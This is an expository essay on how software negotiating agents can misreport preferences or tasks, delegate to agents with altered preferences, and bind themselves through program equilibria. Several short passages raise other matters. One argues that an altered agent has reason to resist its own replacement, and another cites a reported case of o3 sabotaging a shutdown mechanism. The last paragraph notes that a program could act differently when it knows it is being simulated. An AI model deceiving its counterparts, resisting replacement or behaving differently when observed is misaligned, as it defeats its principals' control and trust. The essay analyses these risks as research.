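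The proof does not show which of the two lies benefits the agent telling it, or by how much. If both agents get a utility of 0 from disagreement, B's lie raises B's utility from 0.95 to about 0.958 under Nash's rule and to about 0.968 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A's lie would lower A's utility under either rule.

Barzanti and Mastroleo (2013), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, prove a similar theorem for a broad class of continuous negotiation methods, including step-by-step mediation such as the single-text procedure used in the Camp David talks. They find that one party can manipulate any efficient two-party method in the class if the parties know each other's preferences.

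### How much can an informed liar get?

Armstrong's 2013 post shows how large the gains can be. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an informed liar facing an honest agent can force any single option that is better for both than disagreement. It lowers its declared utility for every competing option until that option looks worse than disagreement. (The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes some further adjustments, so that the remaining option also looks equitable.)

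*Lying in negotiations* extends the result to all bargaining rules. For a fixed utility function of the honest agent, a rule selects an outcome for each possible partner. The liar can get its favourite of these outcomes by claiming to be the corresponding partner, so the choice of rule only determines which outcomes a liar can choose from. In the cluster, A can get as close to 10 as it likes by lowering its claims for Q and R together, and B can do much the same in the other direction.

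To do this reliably, the liar must know the options, the rule, the disagreement point and the other agent's utility function. It must also correctly predict that the other agent will report honestly. Larger lies require more accurate information. Suppose A has overlooked a small electricity charge that makes P worth −1 to B instead of 0. A's most extreme report (−40 for Q and −110 for R) then leaves no lottery that appears to benefit both agents, and A gets nothing. The more moderate report (0 for Q and −14 for R) still gives A 8.75.

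Armstrong leaves open how much an agent can gain by lying if it has only a good estimate of the other's preferences. He suggests that agents could make lying harder by hiding their utility functions, or by dealing with many partners at once so that no single lie works on all of them. They could also examine each other's code, which a later section discusses.

### Why it often pays to seem willing to gamble

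An agent may also be able to lie when its ranking of the outcomes is public. Suppose the operator offers the two companies 12 spare machine-hours, which they lose if they can't agree on a division. Everyone knows both want more hours. A's utility is proportional to its hours, and B's is the square root of its hours, so B is risk-averse and would rather have 6 hours for certain than a coin toss for all 12.

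If both tell the truth, Nash's rule maximises x√(12 − x), where x is A's share, so A gets 8 hours and B gets 4. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) works out the same case for a tariff negotiation, where the risk-averse side's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Risk aversion leaves B with fewer hours because it makes B less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose each agent demands 7 hours and offers the other 5. Rather than accept 5 hours, A would risk a breakdown with a probability of up to 2/7, about 29%, while B would risk only about 15%. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, built software negotiators around this comparison, which goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen. The agent that can tolerate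 less risk makes the next concession, and the process ends at the deal with the largest product of the agents' utility gains.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an agent does better against a more risk-averse opponent with the same ranking of sure outcomes. B therefore gains by claiming a utility function that makes it look less risk-averse. The table gives the hours that A and B receive under Nash's rule:

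| | B claims proportional utility | B claims square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| A claims proportional utility | 6 and 6 | 8 and 4 |
| A claims square-root utility | 4 and 8 | 6 and 6 |

Each agent does better by claiming proportional utility, whatever the other claims. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this game for agents that may claim any attitude to risk except a liking for it. According to Kıbrıs's summary, each agent's best report is the least risk-averse one allowed, and a single good is divided equally. This division favours the agent that was more risk-averse to begin with. B gains two hours by lying, and A cannot respond by claiming less risk aversion because it already claims proportional utility.

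In the cluster example, this kind of lie helps B but not A. If B claims 1.5 for Q instead of 3, it appears willing to accept a 21% chance of R in place of Q, when it would require 43%. Nash's rule then selects Q with probability 7/11 and R otherwise, which is worth (5.09, 4.45). If A changes only its claim for Q, to anything between about 5.7 and 10, the agreement stays the same. The agreement involves only Q and R, and A values R no more than an idle cluster, so changing the number for Q only rescales A's utility for every lottery over the two.

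B can take only a limited amount this way, because Nash's rule gives each agent at least half of its largest possible gain, as measured by the reported preferences. The supporting line at the agreement meets the two axes at twice the agents' gains, so neither agent's largest gain can be more than double what it gets. As long as B admits that P is no worse for it than an idle cluster, A's largest gain is 10, and A gets at least 5. To push A below 5, B has to claim that P would be worse for B than an idle cluster.

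### When it pays to seem cautious

The rule of thumb that an agent should hide its risk aversion can fail if an agreement might turn out worse than disagreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982) point out in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a more risk-averse agent then needs better terms to make up for the risk.

Suppose R is really worth −2 to A, because A's unfinished jobs would lose data. With honest reports, Nash's rule selects Q with probability 39/40 and R otherwise, and A expects 7.75. If A claims that R is worth −3, the rule selects Q for certain and A gets 8. A still ranks the schedules in the same order, but it now seems more averse to R. In the opening table, A gained a unit for the same reason by claiming that R was worth −8/3, although R would not actually have harmed it there.

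Even with riskless outcomes, the rule of thumb depends on which risks an agent dislikes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that an agent can be more averse than another to almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer. Its attitude to gambles that include a breakdown or a similarly bad result matters most.

For example, suppose one version of B values each of its first 5 machine-hours at 1 and each later hour at 1/2. Another version values each of its first 7 hours at 1 and each later hour at 1/10. The second version turns down some gambles between 5 and 12 hours that the first would accept. But when each bargains with A, Nash's rule gives the first version 5 hours and the second 6. The second version has more reason to hold out for a sixth hour because it values that hour as much as each of the first 5.

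The results above also assume that a rule applies a formula to the agents' reports. In a model of bargaining as a war of attrition with private information, Osborne finds that an agent may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. A designer could therefore lose by programming its agent to feign boldness in every setting.

### What happens when both agents lie?

Suppose B answers A's lies with its own by claiming 0 for Q and −2 for P. If A reports honestly, this gives B an expected utility of 5. The following table combines B's lie with A's claim of 0 for Q and −14 for R:

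| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the truth | (7, 3.5) | (4, 5) |
| A lies | (9, 1.5) | (6.81, 2.24) |

If these are the only available reports, the schedulers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, but when both lie, both end up worse off than if they had told the truth. The two lies hide the value of Q, so the rule mixes P and R and never chooses this compromise.

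Slightly larger lies prevent agreement. If B claims to value P at −6 instead of −2, no lottery seems better for both agents than leaving the cluster idle. Armstrong expects that when both sides lie like this, they will usually fail to agree unless one option is best for both.

Economists who studied misreporting games reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981), two agents divide several goods. Each submits a utility function and a way to break ties, and a bargaining rule selects the division. Any division the agents could reach by trading at market prices with equal budgets can also result from an equilibrium of the misreporting game, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own report.

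Suppose the agents have 12 daytime hours and 12 night hours to divide. A values a daytime hour at 3 and a night hour at 1, and B values a daytime hour at 1 and a night hour at 3. With equal shares, each would have 6 hours of each kind, worth 24. In a market, A would then trade its 6 night hours for B's 6 daytime hours. A would end up with all 12 daytime hours and B with all 12 night hours, which is worth 36 to each.

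They can reach this division by lying. Both claim to value every hour equally and ask for the market division whenever several divisions are equally good under the rule. A can't gain by changing its report, because Nash's rule must still give B at least half of B's largest claimed gain, which is 12 of the 24 hours. A can therefore get at most 12 hours, and it already has the 12 it values most. The same reasoning applies to B.

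Sobel's theorem covers a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, extends it to the range-normalised sum and gives conditions under which the market divisions are the only equilibria without randomised reports. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, proves a version for every rule that is efficient and leaves neither agent worse off than under disagreement. In his model, the agents trade goods they already own, so the market division is based on what each brings rather than on equal shares. When two agents report linear utilities in equilibrium, the result is always a market division, so the designers' choice of rule hardly matters in those equilibria.

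### Why Armstrong and the economists reach different conclusions

The economists' results depend on restrictions that the cluster does not impose. In Sobel's model, the goods are divisible and agents must report that they value more of a good at least as much as less of it, so an agent can't claim that any division is worse than getting nothing. In Armstrong's, an agent can claim that any option is worse than disagreement. Armstrong's pessimistic case also assumes that each agent chooses a lie that would work against an honest opponent, while in Sobel's equilibria each agent's report is the best response to what the other actually reports.

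Even when each agent's report is a best response to the other's, the cluster can stay idle. Suppose each agent truthfully reports its utility for its own favourite schedule and for Q, but claims −1,000 for the other's favourite. Nash's rule then selects Q. If both claim −1,000 for Q as well, the cluster stays idle, which is much worse for both agents. In both cases, neither agent could gain even a tenth of a unit by changing its report alone.

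Bad equilibria can also occur when agents trade goods that they already own. In the example with daytime and night hours, both agents could claim to need the two kinds in equal numbers and to have almost no use for a surplus of either. If each starts with 6 hours of each kind, no trade seems worthwhile. Each keeps hours worth 24 to it instead of 36, and neither can gain by changing only its own report. Kıbrıs's theorem doesn't cover this case because the reports aren't linear, and he suggests that a planner could accept only linear reports.

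The restriction to risk-averse reports matters too. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why an agent willing to lie would report only risk-averse preferences, so his version of the game also lets agents claim to like risk. If their reports produce a feasible set that isn't convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

With A's proportional utility and B's square-root utility, any division that gives B between 3 and 6 of the 12 machine-hours can be an equilibrium in this game. A must get at least 6 hours because a coin toss for all 12 is worth that much to it. B must get at least 3 because it values the same coin toss at only 3 certain hours.

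The agent that commits to its report first can choose the division it prefers in this range. A can get 9 hours by moving first, and B can get 6 by doing so. Without an order of moves, both agents may claim too much and end up with the coin toss, though both would prefer a sure division of 8 hours for A and 4 for B. So when more kinds of lies are allowed, the agents no longer predictably split the hours equally, and each has a reason to try to commit first.

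### Can any rule remove the incentive to lie?

*Random dictatorship* is a simple rule that doesn't reward lies. A lottery with fixed probabilities decides which agent chooses the outcome. An agent's report matters only if that agent wins the draw, and reporting truthfully then secures its favourite outcome. In the cluster, a fair draw amounts to the inefficient coin toss between P and R.

Armstrong suspected that every lie-proof bargaining rule is a variant of random dictatorship. Aanund Hylland proved a theorem in 1980 that supports this. It covers rules that ask each agent to report a utility function, with no restriction on the preferences it may report, and then select a lottery over three or more options. Such a rule must be a random dictatorship if no agent can gain by lying and the rule always selects an option that every agent ranks first when there is one.

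The theorem does not rule out lie-proof rules that ignore unanimous wishes. The operator could run Q every night, which would be efficient for these two schedulers, but it would still run Q if both companies came to prefer another schedule. Other lie-proof rules may become available if the agents can report only a narrower range of preferences, but the agents then need a way to verify that their true preferences fall within that range.

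A weaker requirement is that honesty be the best policy on average for agents that don't know each other's preferences. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that worthwhile trades can still be lost under this requirement, even when the agents can pay each other. Suppose A owns an hour of machine time that B might buy. Each privately knows how much the hour is worth to it, and the ranges of possible values overlap. If honesty is the best policy on average, no outside party adds money, and neither agent expects to lose by taking part, then in some cases B won't get the hour even though it values it more than A does.

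Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar, and the price is halfway between the seller's claim and the buyer's. In one well-known equilibrium, a seller who values the hour at 40 cents claims about 52 cents, and a buyer who values it at 60 cents claims about 48. They don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 50 cents. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. The average gain from trade is 9/64 of a dollar, about 84% of the 1/6 that full information would allow, and no other rule that meets the conditions does better for these values.

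Keeping preferences private therefore prevents an agent from lying to get the exact outcome it wants, but the agent still has a reason to misreport them. This misreporting causes losses by preventing deals.

### Lies about tasks

Agents can also lie about the work they have to do. Facts about the world limit these lies. For example, an agent that hides a delivery must still make it.

In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 paper, two delivery agents share a circular route of length 8. The first has letters for two addresses, one next to the post office and one far away. The second has a letter for the point opposite the post office. Each would travel 8 alone, but one round trip can serve both, so honest agents again toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each expects to save 4.

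Now suppose the first agent hides its nearby letter. If the agents must agree on a fixed division of the letters, the second takes the far letter too, because it has to go past that address anyway. The first travels 2 units to deliver the nearby letter secretly, and saves 6 units instead of 4.

Lotteries make this lie unprofitable. With its letter hidden, the first agent seems to need a trip of only 6, so the apparent total saving is 6 and each agent's share is 3. Under the rule, the first agent travels the whole route with probability 3/8, and otherwise it still has to make the secret delivery. Its expected cost is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so it saves only 3.75. But *The case of the lying postman* shows that hiding letters can be profitable in other cases, even with lotteries.

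An agent can also invent tasks. A *phantom* task does not exist, so the lie comes out if another agent has to perform it. A *decoy* is an invented task that the liar can produce when necessary, for example by writing a letter to the address it named. Yagodnick and Rosenschein worked out when each lie can pay under product-maximising rules, with any number of agents. Their results depend on how costs combine:

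- Subadditive costs: doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately.
- Concave costs: adding a task to a larger set never costs more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one.

Whether an agent can gain by misreporting its preferences also depends on which lotteries are permitted. In an all-or-nothing deal, a lottery selects one agent to do all the work. A general lottery can also decide who takes which share.

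| Lie | Subadditive, general lotteries | Subadditive, all-or-nothing | Concave, general lotteries | Concave, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a task | Can pay | Never pays | Can pay | Never pays |
| Invent a phantom task | A large enough penalty deters it | A large enough penalty deters it | Never pays | Never pays |
| Invent a decoy task | Can pay | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

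All-or-nothing deals with concave costs therefore remove the incentive for all three lies, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein showed in their 1989 paper that two delivery agents lose no expected utility by using such deals. However, one agent may have to do all the work, which can take longer than dividing it. When costs are only subadditive, an agent can still gain from decoys, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein found in their 1996 paper that profitable decoys often exist even for a liar that doesn't fully know the other agent's tasks.

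The designers could penalize lies that are discovered. If every lie has some chance of discovery, a large enough penalty makes honesty an agent's best response when the others are honest. But when the task is delivering letters, an agent can hide a letter and quietly deliver it itself, or report a decoy letter that it can produce on demand, and no failed delivery will expose either lie.

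## Does it help to send or become an agent with different preferences?

Reading another agent's code reveals whether it acts on the utility function it declares. But a designer can still build an agent that really has the preferences it would otherwise have to fake. Against an honest B, A raised its expected utility from 7 to 9 by claiming that Q was worth 0 to it and R was worth −14. A's company can get the same 9 by building a scheduler that really is indifferent between Q and an idle cluster and values R at −14. If B inspects the scheduler's code, it will find that the declared preferences are accurate.

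If an agent would profit from misreporting its preferences, its company can instead build an agent that actually has the misreported preferences. If B's company responds by building the agent that B had pretended to be, the companies get (6.81, 2.24), as they did when both agents lied, instead of (7, 3.5).

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asks how a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. His answer is to "make it true". The buyer could move his business elsewhere so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the low price. A better method is an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet lowers the most he will pay without changing what the house is worth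 to him.

A party (the principal) can also commit itself by bargaining through an agent. Schelling notes that the principal can give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time, or choose an agent with incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

Economists call sending an agent with different preferences from one's own *strategic delegation*. With human negotiators, a principal has to choose among the people available. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people could in principle choose the preferences of AI agents much more freely. They describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain. An agent might also change its own preferences before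 bargaining, if it expects the change to lead to a result that is better by its current preferences.

### Choosing an agent's attitude to risk

In the earlier example of 12 spare machine-hours, A's company has proportional utility and B's has square-root utility. Before the talks, each company chooses an exponent for its agent's utility function. A's agent values x hours at xᵃ, and B's agent values the remaining hours at (12 − x)ᵇ. Neither exponent may exceed 1, so neither agent likes risk. Each company can see the other's agent, and the agents then divide the hours using Nash's rule.

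We can solve the second stage first. Nash's rule maximises xᵃ(12 − x)ᵇ, which is largest where a/x = b/(12 − x). A therefore gets

x = 12a/(a + b).

In the first stage, each company's share rises with the exponent it chooses, whatever the other chooses. Both choose 1, and each gets 6 hours.

Faithful agents would have given 8 hours to A's company and 4 to B's, so delegation moves two hours from A's company to B's, just as the false reports did in Crawford and Varian's game. If both companies valued hours by their square root, faithful agents would already split them equally, and neither company would gain if both sent agents with different preferences. But if only one company did so, the other would get only 4 hours.

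### Agents that do not mind failure

A designer can also choose how much an agent minds leaving without a deal. *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009) studies a principal that pays its negotiator a share of the winnings, plus a bonus if the talks fail.

Suppose the parties are dividing a dollar, and the negotiator keeps 10% of what it wins. Nash's rule splits the dollar equally whatever the percentage, because the percentage only rescales the negotiator's utility. Now suppose the principal also promises the negotiator a bonus if the talks fail. With a bonus of 5 cents, failure is as good for the negotiator as winning 50 cents, so Nash's rule awards it 75 cents, of which the principal keeps 67.5. With a bonus of 10 cents, the negotiator wins the whole dollar and the principal keeps 90 cents, provided the other side still signs when it gains nothing. The principal never pays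 the bonus, because the talks succeed.

Only one side delegates in Kirstein's model. Suppose instead that both companies can decide how many machine-hours their agents consider a failure to be worth. Nash's rule then gives each agent its own number plus half of whatever remains of the 12 hours. The table gives the hours for A and B:

| | B's number is 0 | B's number is 6 | B's number is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
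| A's number is 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 9 | 0 and 12 |
| A's number is 6 | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 | No deal |
| A's number is 12 | 12 and 0 | No deal | No deal |

If the two numbers add up to more than 12, the agents refuse every division and the hours lapse, although both companies would have preferred almost any deal. If they add up to exactly 12, neither company can gain by changing its number, so every such pair is an equilibrium and the theory no longer predicts the split. Two agents that both hold out for 12 are also in equilibrium, because neither company can win any hours by changing only its own agent.

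Mistakes in the instructions that principals give their agents make a deal less certain but can reduce the number of possible equilibrium splits. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993), principals communicate imperfectly with their agents, who sometimes fail to agree and have to turn to something like arbitration. Using numerical calculations, Burtraw finds a single equilibrium. As the noise shrinks, this equilibrium approaches one of the many that exist without noise.

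In the machine-hours example, suppose two numbers are meant to add up to 12, but each comes out slightly too high or too low at random. The talks would then fail about half the time, so each company would have a reason to leave some margin. This kind of noise seems likely with trained agents because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, developers can't be sure what such an agent is optimising.

Delegation can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone can see the contracts between principals and agents, any efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game with delegates. For example, if two agents are dividing 12 and one accepts no less than 8 while the other accepts no less than 4, only one division is acceptable to both. But since the theorem covers every efficient outcome, it gives no reason to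 expect a fair one.

### When an agreement leaves both principals worse off

In the machine-hours example, any agreement uses all 12 hours, so delegation can waste hours only by preventing a deal. When the parties also decide how much to contribute to something they share, delegation can make the agreement itself worse.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two nations that each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation's principal can send a negotiator who cares more about the private good than she does. If the talks fail, each nation's spending is set by its principal under *weak delegation* and by its negotiator under *strong delegation*.

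In one numerical example, the two principals have the same preferences. Each one's taste for the private good is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each would spend 80% of her resources on the public good if acting alone.

| Arrangement | Negotiator's taste for the private good | Share spent on the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 80% | 1.2781 |
| The principals negotiate themselves | 0.2 | 90% | 1.3395 |
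| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 86% | 1.3268 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 75% | 1.2227 |

Weak delegation preserves about four fifths of the gain from honest negotiation. It can't leave a principal worse off than she would be without a deal, because she can always represent herself and refuse any agreement that is worse for her.

Strong delegation removes this protection. A negotiator who cares little about emissions would cut them less after a breakdown, which makes a breakdown worse for the other side and forces it to concede more. Both principals use this tactic, and in the example they end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. Segendorff also lets the principals choose how much power to give their negotiators. In equilibrium they give them full power, so having the choice doesn't prevent the loss.

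For the schedulers, strong delegation would mean that the agents still controlled the machines after talks failed. This creates a difficulty for *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor that tries to take threats out of bargaining. It proposes a disagreement point at which each agent does what is best for itself, given what the other does. A commenter replied that this would give agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining.

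Both sides can also lose in other models. *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) studies the division of two private goods and finds that both parties delegate strategically unless their tastes are identical. One may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly* (Chatterjee and Saha, 2013) finds that when both sides delegate, the total shrinks so much that they can't both gain.

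### Does the other side have to see the agent?

These models assume that each side can see whom it is dealing with. Suppose B's company could replace its agent in secret. A's offers could not respond to a change A didn't see, so a tougher agent would only turn down offers the company wanted to accept. The company would do better to send a faithful agent, and A would expect one. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) credit Michael Katz with the general criticism that hidden contracts can't serve as commitments. They add that the formal analysis is less clear-cut, because Fershtman and Kalai later found conditions under which even unobserved delegation can affect the division.

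Secrecy may even help the side that receives an offer. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* analyses take-it-or-leave-it offers between agents whose decision rules are opaque and finds that opacity helps the responder. It helps because the proposer is unsure what the responder's agent will accept.

The choice of agent must also be hard to reverse. If A expects B's company to replace a stubborn agent once the talks stall, A can wait. A could also pay the company to replace the agent. Schelling raises the same problem for the house buyer, since the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

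The advantage survives some kinds of renegotiation. In a model of two competing firms, *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that managers' contracts keep their strategic value if the owners can revise them only before they become common knowledge. However, with this renegotiation many more outcomes become possible, including the one that maximises joint profit. For software, the corresponding safeguard would be a deadline after which nobody can replace the agent.

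### What happens when people bargain through agents?

Most experiments on delegation use the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer proposes how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Without delegates, about half of proposers offer an equal split, and responders often reject offers below 20% of the sum.

Fershtman and Gneezy added a delegate to this game and found that proposers kept a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether using one was required or optional. Commitment can't explain this result, because the proposers weren't using their delegates to commit themselves. When a responder used a delegate that the proposer couldn't observe, the responder's share fell, because others thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. The simple argument about hidden contracts predicts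 that an unobserved delegate would have no effect.

*Bargaining through agents* (Schotter and colleagues, 2000) found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals bargained directly. The paper suggests this is one reason why face-to-face bargaining works so well in laboratories but often breaks down elsewhere.

Some of these effects may come from how people feel about responsibility. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in *Self-interest Through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. But Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, found that proposals in a variant of the ultimatum game were significantly higher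 when principals had to use agents. They conclude that the result can depend on the responder's power to reject and on the structure of the agent's contract.

These experiments don't directly test the theory of chosen preferences, since the agents were people with preferences of their own. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) comes closer, with an experiment on competing firms in which owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did, which was sensible because the managers didn't respond to unequal contracts as the theory assumes. A company choosing an exponent for its scheduler would also need to know how the other agent will actually respond.

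### The agent keeps its preferences after the talks

The effects of a false report can end with the negotiation, but an agent with altered preferences acts on them in everything else it does. Suppose B's risk-neutral agent has won its 6 hours, and the operator offers to exchange them for a coin toss between 13 hours and nothing. The agent accepts, because the toss yields 6.5 hours on average. To B's company, with its square-root utility, the toss is worth only 3.25 certain hours, less than the 4 hours that a faithful agent would have won.

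Agents that do not mind failure can do more harm. If an agent values an idle cluster at 6 hours and later holds a contract for only 5, it has a reason to shut the cluster down. The version of A's scheduler that is indifferent between Q and an idle cluster might turn down Q on a night when nothing better is on offer, and A's company would then lose 8 units.

The company could use the altered agent only for the talks and then replace it. This works if the company can't replace the agent too early and the agent doesn't prevent its own replacement. A risk-neutral agent has a reason to prevent its replacement, because its successor would turn down gambles that the risk-neutral agent favours. Hadfield and Koh ask more generally whether AI agents will let people alter the agents' preferences, and cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

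An agent that alters its own preferences may also leave no unaltered version to change them back. It would then have to schedule the restoration in advance, in a way that its altered self could not cancel.

### Could agents bargain over their original preferences?

One possible defence is for agents to bargain using the preferences they had before they could gain by changing them. In the machine-hours example, Nash's rule would then use B's original square-root utility and divide the hours 8 and 4, whatever exponent B's company had since put into its agent. Altering the agent would not help B's company in the talks, and the company would still face the later disadvantages.

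The original preferences are much harder to verify than the present ones. Code shows how an agent chooses now, and an archived copy shows how it chose when the copy was made. Neither shows whether the designer chose those preferences with bargaining in mind. B's company could have given its agent an exponent of 1 from the beginning, so no earlier version with different preferences would exist. The relevant preferences would then be the company's own, which may not be written down anywhere, and the company would again have an incentive to lie if asked about them.

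Even with complete records, the agents would have to agree on which date's preferences to use. An early version of the scheduler might have had no preferences about machine-hours, while a later one might already have been built for the talks. Preferences can also change for ordinary reasons. If B's company had found new customers and no longer minded risk, the rule would still hold its agent to the old, more cautious preferences.

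Finally, the altered agent has to accept the result. Suppose B's agent values failure at 6 hours, but A follows the rule and offers only the 4 hours that the agent's original preferences justify. B's agent refuses, so A loses the 8 hours it would have kept. If A can still change its offer, it would rather give B's agent 6 hours and keep 6, which rewards the alteration. The rule therefore deters such changes only if A can commit to it before B's company chooses its agent.

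## How can software agents bind themselves to a joint plan?

A binding commitment between the schedulers usually has to be conditional, because neither agent will want to bind itself while the other stays free.

Conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two agents instead each promise to cooperate exactly when the other does, the promises hold whether both cooperate or both refuse.

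Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action that results from it. A software agent's commitment can be a file.

### Programs that compare files

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Like the lying schedulers, the programmers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither shares and each gets 1.

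Now suppose that each programmer submits a program, and that a computer runs the two programs and carries out their decisions. Both submit this one:

1. Compare the text of this program with the text of the other program.
2. If the texts are identical, share.
3. Otherwise, withhold.

Both programs share, and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else faces a program that withholds, and gets at most 1. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs that can read each other and where neither programmer gains by submitting a different one.

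Identical programs can still play different roles. Tennenholtz's general version lists an action for every player, and each copy looks up which player it represents. The two schedulers could each submit the same file, which signs Q for whichever company it represents if the two files match, and signs nothing otherwise.

Every program also has to reach a decision. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops and gives a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows another solution, which is to treat a program that never stops as if it had chosen a default action, such as withholding.

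Exact matching is brittle. If B's designer adds a comment to the file, the comparison fails, even though the program would act the same. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to compile it beforehand. The schedulers' designers would also have to agree on the whole text, including the joint plan, before either program ran.

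### Programs that prove things about each other

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

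Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself.

If the system can prove the statement "both FairBots cooperate", each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each cooperates. The system can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

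The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how their designers wrote them. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and they can use different formal systems if those systems share a suitable core. For the cluster, "cooperate" could mean signing a document that authorises the Nash lottery.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 3 when defecting would get it 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by requiring a second proof, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. It must search for the second proof in a slightly stronger formal system, or it would not cooperate with its own copies.

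A real program can't search for proofs forever, so it must stop at some maximum proof length. The programs still cooperate with each other if this limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some of the paper's results depend on open questions about how long certain proofs have to be.

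The more serious obstacle is that a proof about the other program's output may be difficult or impossible to find if that program is a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also predict what the other will do by running it. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever decides.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that avoids this endless chain. In the disk-space example, the program shares without running a simulation with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the simulated action. When two such programs meet, the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain shares without simulating, and all the others copy it, so both programs are certain to share.

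A program that always withholds gets 4 when its opponent shares outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3, less than the 3 it would get by sharing. With these payoffs, withholding does worse than sharing as long as the probability that the opponent shares outright is below 2/3. Lowering that probability makes withholding less attractive but lengthens the chain.

Simulation works even on programs that nobody can interpret. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) counts this as an advantage over proofs. But simulation requires a runnable copy of the other program, including any data that affects its decision. The other program must also be unable to tell when it is being simulated, since it could otherwise share when simulated and withhold when the interaction is real.

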